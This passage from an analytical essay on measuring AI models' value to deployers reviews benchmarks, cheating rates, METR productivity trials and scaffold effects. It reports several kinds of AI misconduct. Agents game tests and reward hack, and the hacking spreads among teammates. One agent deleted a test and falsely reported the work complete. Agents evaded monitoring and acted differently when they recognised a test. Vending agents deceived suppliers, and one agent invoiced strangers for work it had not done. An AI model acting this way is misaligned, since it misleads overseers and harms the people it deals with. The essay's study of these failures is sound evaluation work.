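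A model's ability poorly predicts its cheating rate in this table. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are all among the strongest public models, yet their rates range from 0.8% to 19.5%. Newer models from the same company don't necessarily cheat more, since the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. If a run with cheating is worth nothing and two models are equally good in all their other runs, a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs achieves 99.2% of its potential value, while one that cheats in 62.8% achieves 37.2%.

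Cheating can make a model look more able than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. However, a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 26.1% may underestimate the models' ability.

Evidence from real use suggests that lack of ability and bad conduct often occur together. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent, asked to convert a set of software tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't convert and reported that the conversion was complete. A more capable agent might have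 had nothing to hide, so improving its skill could also have improved its honesty in that session. The formula treats q and a as separate, but changing one may also change the other.

### The same model in different company

The share of runs in which a program does its task also depends on the environment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. Even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

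Agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat again on a new problem. When the new problem's record was empty, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of the agents who had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

A designer who has tested one copy of program C alone therefore shouldn't assume that each copy in a team of 50 will do its task in 60% of runs. Designer's value can account for this if someone measures q with teammates present, because it averages over environments and each environment can have its own q.

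Tests may be unusual environments. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% after a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single test, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a model that recognises a test may look more reliable there than it would be in use.

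Monitoring can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates for this reason.

### Is one combined score enough?

A buyer who must choose between B and C and can't change either needs the combined score. C achieves 0.95 when it does the task, and it does the task in 60% of runs, but the buyer still has to combine the two figures and compare the result with 0.8. The combined score also allows for trade-offs. If q rose to 0.9, C would be worth more than B, but a buyer who insisted on a program that always does its task would still reject it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, described the buyer's interest by saying, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." The buyer wants to know how a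 model will behave as delivered, and its unused ability doesn't help to answer that.

People making other decisions need separate measures of skill and conduct. A developer can't tell from a score of 0.57 whether a program needs more skill, like D, or better conduct, like C. A regulator may care less about what C does for its present owner than about what it could do for a thief who found a way to make it do the task every time. A buyer who plans to add better supervision would want to know that C could rise to 0.95, while D would stay at 0.57 because it already does its task in every run.

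Reporting a separate score for each skill doesn't necessarily show whether a model lacks a skill or just doesn't use it. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should base their tests on an explicit theory of capability, and describes one that records which of several skills a test-taker has mastered. Answering 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with the required skills answers question i correctly with probability 1 − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance of a slip. Anyone else guesses correctly with probability gᵢ. Since sᵢ depends only on the question, the theory has no term for a model that can subtract but often declines to. Such a model could look as if it lacked the skill.

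*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) encounters a similar difficulty. It estimates an AI agent's strength along several dimensions and compares this with what a job requires. The model could include a separate number for each agent that raises or lowers its chance of success on every task alike. But we can't tell from a single agent's results whether this number is low or its overall capability is low. Giving all agents the same number solves this statistical problem, and in simulated data it raised the correlation between estimated and true overall capability from 0.12 to 0.98. With this change, an agent that held back equally on every task would receive a lower capability estimate.

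To tell whether a low-scoring agent lacks the ability or isn't trying, an evaluator would have to change something that affects its willingness but not its skill, and see whether its results change. For example, the evaluator could change what the agent has been told about the consequences of a high score. More questions of the same kind wouldn't separate the two explanations. If the results stay the same after the change, the agent may lack the ability, or the change may not have been enough to make it try.

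## How close do current tests come to measuring value to the deployer?

The comparison between programs B and C was simple because the example supplied every probability and utility. A **deployer**, the company or person that puts a finished model to work, has to estimate these from tests that somebody else designed. A test of designer's value for a real deployer would need four things:

- a named deployer with particular work to do
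- a measure of that deployer's utility, such as money earned or hours saved
- all the costs the deployer would bear, including the cost of checking and repairing the program's work
- a baseline, meaning what the deployer would have obtained from the best available alternative

**Net value** combines them:

Net value of P = V(P) − V(best alternative to P)

Both values are what remains after costs.

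Suppose a firm needs 100 market summaries a month, and each sound one is worth $200 to it. A freelancer charges $120 and does the job well, which leaves the firm $80 per summary. A program charges $2. An employee spends $15 worth of time checking each of its summaries, 30% of them have faults that cost $60 to repair, and 2% contain an error that nobody catches and that costs the firm $500. Per summary, the program is worth

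200 − 2 − 15 − 0.3 × 60 − 0.02 × 500 = $155

The program's net value over the freelancer is $75 per summary, or $7,500 a month. For a firm that already has an older program worth $150 per summary, the net value is only $5. If each summary were worth only $100, the firm would go without rather than pay a freelancer $120, so the program's net value would be $55.

Repair costs can reverse the decision. If 80% of the summaries had faults, and each faulty one cost $130 to repair because the employee had to redo the research, the program would be worth $69 per summary. The firm should then keep the freelancer, even though the program would still have some value.

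The subtraction cancels the arbitrary zero of each deployer's utility scale, so net values are easier to compare across deployers than raw scores, although their units can still differ.

### Grading finished work

Many evaluations give a model a realistic piece of work and grade what it delivers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI released 220 of the tasks with an automated grading service. In October 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and had been improving roughly linearly over time.

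GDPval has a clear baseline, an expert working without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues also analysed whether a model with a human overseer could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than such an expert, which is close to asking about net value. But that analysis assumes a typical employer, and a particular employer may have cheaper experts, stricter standards or work that differs from the sample. Errors also cost some employers far more than others. In the summaries example, rare uncaught errors cost $10 per summary, five times the program's fee.

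Models did better on GDPval when they had more background on the task, more time to reason, and better scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model). A score therefore measures a model together with these choices. A deployer who wants the same results has to pay for the extra computing and for someone to write the background.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how much remote work AI can automate. Automation is a demanding standard, since the agent's work has to replace a human worker's. It suits a client who will either accept the work as it is or reject it, but it may miss most of the value to a client who can repair the work. If every one of the program's summaries had a fault that cost $60 to repair, none would be usable as delivered, but the program would still be worth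 $113 per summary, $33 more than the freelancer.

### Would the maintainer accept the code?

In open-source software, a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept into the code. In June 2026, Lu, Pan and colleagues presented FrontierCode, which they describe as the first benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an AI's work (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a harder version in October (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026).

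More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted total of the points it earns.

FrontierCode's tasks leave much unstated, as real requests do. A prompt might report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a related part of the code, and an agent that fixes only the reported one can lose credit. Cognition contrasts these tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions list which features a piece of software needs and which it can omit, and require it to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original.

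Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in October, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The ranking depends on the standard, since SWE-2, another model in Cognition's table, came third on the previous version with 50.0% but sixth on the new one with 23.9%. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria and draws on 55% more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, so the drop could come from stricter grading, unfamiliar projects or larger tasks.

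FrontierCode nearly specifies a deployer, because the people who set the standard are the ones who would have to maintain the code. It also reports the average price of an attempt, which matters to a team with many small fixes to make. But it doesn't count the time a maintainer would spend reading the result, and a solution that needs one more line scores zero, the same as a useless one. The score also doesn't reflect how much the project needed the change or what a human contributor would have charged for it.

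The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and audits of these solutions often found overlooked edge cases. In one case, an auditing agent found a security flaw in the merged code. Some work that fails the test might therefore have been good enough for the project.

### Businesses scored by their bank balance

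A business has a simpler measure of success in its bank balance. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, uses this measure in *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year and tells it that only the final balance counts. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email and stocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

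By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428 and Grok 4.7 at $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5's $11,182.

The value of such a result depends on the baseline. A deployer who never rents the machine keeps the $500, so GPT-6 Astra adds about $15,000. An agent that rented the machine and then did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra makes about $47,500 less. If the estimate is right, the deployer should hire a person who can follow that strategy unless the person costs at least that much more than the model.

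Running the model also costs money. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the agent's instructions set the price at $100 per million, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark. A deployer would use the real price instead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a run of that length would cost $2,400 to $4,000. Andon Labs plots the estimated cost of a run against the score, so a deployer can correct the score for this cost.

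A balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, and a real company whose agent did this could lose its suppliers or be sued.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised that it was being tested. It remembered details from the benchmark's paper, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. If its suspicion caused its caution, the score may underestimate what it would earn in a real shop. But it might be a cautious trader in real shops too, and a simulation it recognises can't show which explanation is right.

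### The same kind of test with real money

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* replaced the simulation with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the conditions. On November 30, 2026, three models each started five businesses of their own choosing, with $1,000 for each. The models had bank accounts, web hosting and a way to take payments, but they had no human help and could not contact strangers to make sales. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

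| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but finished well behind a model that sold nothing. A program that did nothing would have beaten all three models by keeping the whole $1,000. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake first place for a sign of business skill.

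These losses are weaker evidence than they seem against the results of Vending-Bench, where the leading models make thousands of dollars. GPT-6 Astra gained about $15,000 in a simulated year, or about $41 a day, which would come to $132 over 77 hours. New businesses also tend to have expenses before they have customers, whoever runs them. A longer trial might have ended in profit or in larger losses.

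The tasks also differ. The simulated machine already has a location and passing customers, while the real businesses had to invent a product and find buyers. An agent could be good at managing stock but bad at creating demand. To separate this explanation from the effect of the simulation itself, the same models would have to run real vending machines for a comparable period.

Bank balances can also leave out the largest expense. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing and spent $360 on transactions, but running the models cost around $2,800, so the bank accounts would have shown only about a ninth of the loss. One agent also sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, but if anyone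 had paid, the money would have appeared in the agent's balance as revenue.

### Agents that bargained for real people

Few tests identify their deployers as clearly as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. An agent then bargained on each person's behalf in an online marketplace, and nobody could step in once the bargaining had started.

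Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a less powerful model. Agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods from those deals.

Random assignment made it possible to compare two programs working for the same person. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The median price in all four markets was only $12, so a few dollars made a noticeable difference.

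Much of this advantage came at the other party's expense. In a separate estimate that controlled for the models on both sides, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. As in the game of chicken, a program's value to one person depends on which programs everyone else uses. Someone who upgrades while the others still have Haiku gains on every trade, but this price advantage almost disappears once everyone has upgraded.

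Additional deals could still benefit both sides, provided the agents know what their owners want. An interview of less than ten minutes doesn't guarantee that they do. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

The employees' opinions don't match the prices. Before learning which market was real, they ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

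Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and worries that the same could happen in real markets. They may instead have cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars. They could see all four results when ranking them, which makes this explanation more plausible. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Opus is clearly better if utility means money, but only possibly better if it means satisfaction.

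Project Deal compares two programs, but it can't show whether either was better than no program, because it has no market in which people bargained for themselves. Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that many of them thought it was better than no program. But they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the model, and nobody charged them for the service.

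### Working with and without AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has made the comparison that Project Deal lacks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025), it asked 16 developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own software projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

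Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although both the developers and outside experts had expected it to save time.

Randomly assigning which tasks allow AI comes closest to measuring net value as defined here. A deployer wants to know how outcomes differ with and without the program, but a person can't do the same task both ways without the first attempt affecting the second. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so the difference in their outcomes estimates what AI contributed.

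Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't would be less reliable than random assignment. Those who choose it may be faster workers or have easier tasks, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Kosoy's evidential score has the same fault. Random assignment is closer to the causal score, because it installs the program regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead someone to choose it.

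Another advantage of measuring total time is that it includes work nobody thought to list. The total covers writing a prompt, waiting for an answer, reading the code and repairing it. FrontierCode would need a separate estimate for each of these.

But hours are only part of a deployer's utility, and the trial didn't value the finished work or subtract the price of the tools. It also measured an average for one kind of developer. Someone who has worked on a project for five years is a strong baseline, and the same tools might have saved time for a newcomer who had to learn the code first.

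### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

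METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because those tasks might be randomly assigned to the group without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

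A few such tasks can have a large effect on the measured saving. Suppose a developer has six tasks that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Using AI for all seven reduces the total from 50 hours to 29, a saving of 42%. If the developer keeps the longest task out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 10%.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. It also fails if they drop tasks afterwards, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Timing also became unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

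Some developers also said they chose different kinds of task when they could use agents. The time saved on tasks they would have done anyway leaves out the value of work they would not otherwise have attempted. Others said the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions.

Using an AI tool can change how well people work both with it and without it. With practice, people get more out of the tool, so a trial with beginners may underestimate its long-term value. But they may also get slower without it. One developer compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people lose some of their skill at working without AI, its measured benefit grows even though they finish no more work with it than before. The baseline should be workers who still have that skill if a firm is considering AI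 for the first time, and the firm's current workers if it is deciding whether to give AI up.

Models change faster than trials can measure them. The first trial tested the AI tools available from February to June 2025. When METR published the second set of results in February 2026, it warned that AI was probably already saving developers more time than in early 2025. Neither result would help a deployer much in choosing between the models available in December 2026. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate but take longer, and even with 800 tasks, the estimate for new developers had a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide.

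METR has considered several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer be the ones they wanted to do. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away more of the people who depend on AI and would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

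### When a benchmark and practice disagree

Models were already passing many programming tests when the first trial found a slowdown. SWE-bench Verified, then a leading benchmark, gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its solution. METR (2026) had maintainers review solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

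One explanation is that the tests check too little. Code can give the right output and still break a project's conventions or make the project harder to maintain. FrontierCode adds criteria on the assumption that this is a large part of the problem.

METR offers a more favourable explanation. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The rejection of half the solutions therefore doesn't prove that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. To test this, researchers could give the agents the maintainers' comments, then measure how many solutions pass a second review and how much of the maintainers' time it takes.

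The lack of a second attempt can't explain the slowdown in the trial, though, because those developers could correct the AI as often as they liked, and the result included the time they spent doing so. More likely, they knew their own code so well that little was left for AI to speed up, or they hadn't yet learned when to rely on it. The returning developers' later results are consistent with both better models and more practice, but the two changed together, so the trials can't separate their effects.

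Even with a perfectly accurate merge rate, a deployer would still need to know how long the solutions take to review and how long the work would take by hand. Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems, 60 of its solutions pass the tests, and half of those are good enough to merge. If a maintainer spends 15 minutes reviewing each of the 60, the project gets 30 usable solutions for 15 hours of work. If each problem would have taken two hours by hand, those 30 solutions replace 60 hours of work, so the agent saves 45 hours overall. At 20 minutes per problem, they replace only ten hours, so the project loses five hours by using the agent, even though the benchmark score is still 60%.

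The table sets the six main evaluations against the four requirements.

| Evaluation | Deployer | Utility | Costs counted | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A typical employer in each of 44 occupations | Quality of the finished work | Time and money, in a separate analysis that includes human oversight | An expert without AI |
| Remote Labor Index | A typical client for remote work | Whether AI can do the work in place of a person | No allowance for work the client could repair | A human remote worker |
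| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers of particular open-source projects | Whether the code meets their standards for merging | Price of running the model, reported beside the score | None |
| Vending-Bench 2 | An imaginary vending company | Bank balance after a year | Stock and the daily fee; estimated price of running the model reported separately | None in the score; a separate estimate for a good human strategy |
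| Project Deal | 69 Anthropic employees | Prices, number of deals and the employees' own rankings | Money paid for goods, but not the price of running the agents | A weaker model; no comparison with people bargaining for themselves |
| METR's developer trials | Experienced open-source developers | Time taken per task | The developer's time, including checking and repair, but not the price of the tools | The same developers without AI |

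## When should a capability evaluation be tied to one deployment?

Benchmark scores are usually reported for a model, but nobody deploys a model by itself. Someone first adds a scaffold, or harness, made up of instructions, tools, a memory, a spending limit and a rule for when to stop. Designer's value applies to the program, which is the model together with its scaffold, so one model can be part of thousands of programs, each with its own value.

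### What a model is worth to a deployer

A deployer who can choose the scaffold wants the best program within reach. This suggests a definition:

Value of model M to deployer D = the highest V(M + s) among all scaffolds s that D can afford

V is the value to the designer, D, calculated with D's probabilities and utility function and net of D's costs. This definition applies the formal proposals to current practice, though none of them contains it. It is closest to bounded optimality, except that the model and the budget, rather than a machine, limit the programs a designer can run.

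The scaffold can matter a lot to the firm that needs 100 market summaries a month. A freelancer left it $80 per summary, a program with many faults $69, and a program with few faults $155. Suppose the $69 program is a model with a one-line prompt, and the $155 program is the same model connected to a database of market research. If the connection costs $3,000 a month, or $30 per summary, the better program still leaves $125, so the firm should build it. A smaller firm needing ten summaries a month would pay $300 per summary for the connection. Its best program is the $69 one, so it should keep the freelancer.

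### Estimating the maximum from below

An evaluator can't try every scaffold and may miss the best one, so elicitation gives only a lower bound on the maximum value. A model that holds back on purpose lowers the estimate further. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

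A simple form of elicitation is to let an agent work longer. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI tested leading models on seven benchmarks, and more compute raised their success rates by up to 25%. Tasks that take human experts longer also needed more tokens, and newer models gained the most. A fixed token limit can therefore hide some of the progress between successive models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used larger token budgets with a single simple scaffold, still describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

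A deployer may do better with a budget below the maximum. AISI notes that setting the limit too low underestimates a model, while setting it too high means paying for tokens that achieve nothing. Suppose that raising the limit from $1 to $5 per task lifts an agent's success rate from 40% to 55%, and that the agent always spends the full amount. The extra $4 per task buys 0.15 more successes on average, so the higher limit is worth paying for only if each success is worth more than about $27.

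An estimate from elicitation can also be too high. If ten scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests each on 50 tasks, the best score will typically be about 61% by chance. Testing the winner again on new tasks would correct this. An evaluator may also spend more than a particular deployer could, in which case the result is a lower bound only for deployers who can spend as much.

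Scaffolds affect cost as well as success. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. With the same model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was hard to explain by chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A solution that costs 10 cents in one scaffold could cost $4 in another, and comparing success rates would not reveal this.

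Adding more to a scaffold doesn't always help. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment that measured the contribution of each part. Long-term memory raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3, but the system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the computing set-up can also shift scores, by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

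### Why safety depends on the deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most safety questions cannot be answered until someone specifies where and how a model will be used. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all to stop it from writing phishing emails, and this would also prevent legitimate marketing.

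In terms of designer's value, the model's output is the same in both cases, but the histories that follow have different utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to models that game their rewards.

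Models often can't tell a good use from a bad one, as the argument shows, but some are still more dangerous than others, since a model that writes broken code is little help to a hacker. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out early what the newest models would let attackers do. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Agents may also have more context than the models of 2024. An agent that both writes the email and builds the web page could recognise the fraud, although a careful criminal could give the two jobs to separate agents.

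Engineers in older fields already test systems in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that a safety assessment of a self-driving car covers the road layouts, speed limits and weather in which it will operate. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Research on frontier models is mostly "upstream" and examines, without reference to any particular application, whether a model could evade human control or produce harmful content.

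### A public test of whole applications

NIST, the US standards agency, tests complete applications in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, which is described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST (2025) defines context as the users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings, including social and organisational ones. A designer would need to know much the same things to estimate a program's value.

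The pilot had three scenarios. In one, applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In the others, they had to plan meals that respected a user's diet or plan trips without inventing facts. NIST tested the applications with a fixed set of prompts, with people who tried to make them break the rules, and with people who used them normally. Experts then assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

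NIST published example scores for three applications. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application and scenario | Fixed prompts | Attempts to break the rules | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. But the scores for a single application also differed between fixed prompts and normal use. Fixed prompts made application B look less risky and application C look much more risky. There were only three fixed prompts for television and eight for meals, one of which asked for hamburgers that were "the more raw, the better". Different prompts might have changed the scores considerably.

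These results support NIST's decision to use several kinds of test. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, published by GovCIO Media & Research, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki says that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. ARIA still does not measure value to a deployer, because its testers imagined wanting to plan a meal or a trip, and its scores leave out the cost of the application and what the testers could have found without it.

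### Why measure potential instead?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, take the opposite view for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a human at most tasks. Under their principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", a system that can do the required tasks well enough counts as AGI even if nobody uses it. They object to definitions that require a system to have replaced human workers, because laws, social attitudes or ethical concerns might keep a capable system out of use.

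Suppose a program diagnoses an illness as well as the best doctors, but the law forbids hospitals to use it. Its value to a law-abiding hospital is zero. If the law changes, its value rises even though the program is the same. A researcher who tracks technical progress would want a measure that doesn't change with the law.

Tying every capability evaluation to one deployment is also impractical. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its users have thought of a use for it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the decision is hard to reverse because anyone can copy them. Running a separate trial for every deployment would also take too long. METR's trials of coding tools took months, and models kept improving in the meantime.

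Measuring potential still requires choosing tasks. Morris and colleagues grade performance against skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system at least the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, so someone must decide which tasks to count. They also recommend realistic tasks that people value, so the choice depends on somebody's utility function. Google DeepMind continued this work in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework of cognitive abilities.

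Designer's value is also a kind of potential, because a designer calculates it before installing anything. The disagreement is therefore more about how specific the imagined deployment should be than about whether to wait for a real one. A hospital choosing software for next month should include the law in its calculation, but a government planning for the next decade should leave it out because it can change the law.

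### Predicting results from general abilities

We may be able to measure a model once and then predict how well it would do many different jobs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for describing tasks and models on the same scales.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for what a task can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding what other people believe. A language model used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more for each rubric. The researchers also gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For instance, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because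 the second demand is 4 and the model's ability on that scale is only 2.

For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor estimated the model's chance of success from the 18 demands and from how hard the answer was to guess. One way to judge such a predictor is to measure how often it gives a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

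| Questions to predict | Right order | Average error in predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the predictor | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 81% | 2 percentage points |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained to make the same predictions directly from the text did as well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the predictor that used the demands took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

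A deployer can use such forecasts to decide which tasks to give to a program. Suppose each success is worth $10, each failure costs $30, and the program succeeds 70% of the time. Using it for every task loses an average of $2 per task. But if half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%, the deployer can give it only the easier half and gain an average of $6 on each. The average success rate alone would not show that any task was worth giving to the program.

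The figures for new benchmarks are the most relevant to a new deployment but also the weakest. Accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as most leading models now do. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is long out of date. Few of the benchmarks required a model to act over many steps, so the method has had little testing on work like running a shop or maintaining software. It also predicts only whether a model will succeed, so the deployer would still have to work out how much harm mistakes would do and whether the program would cheat.

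### When the designer is a malicious user

In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the designer who chooses the scaffold is someone who wants to do harm, and the model's net value to that person is its **uplift**. For a user who cares only about completing one harmful project, uplift is the increase in the chance of success over the best alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend assessing "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. They report that openly available models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but a substantial amount in the production of intimate images without consent.

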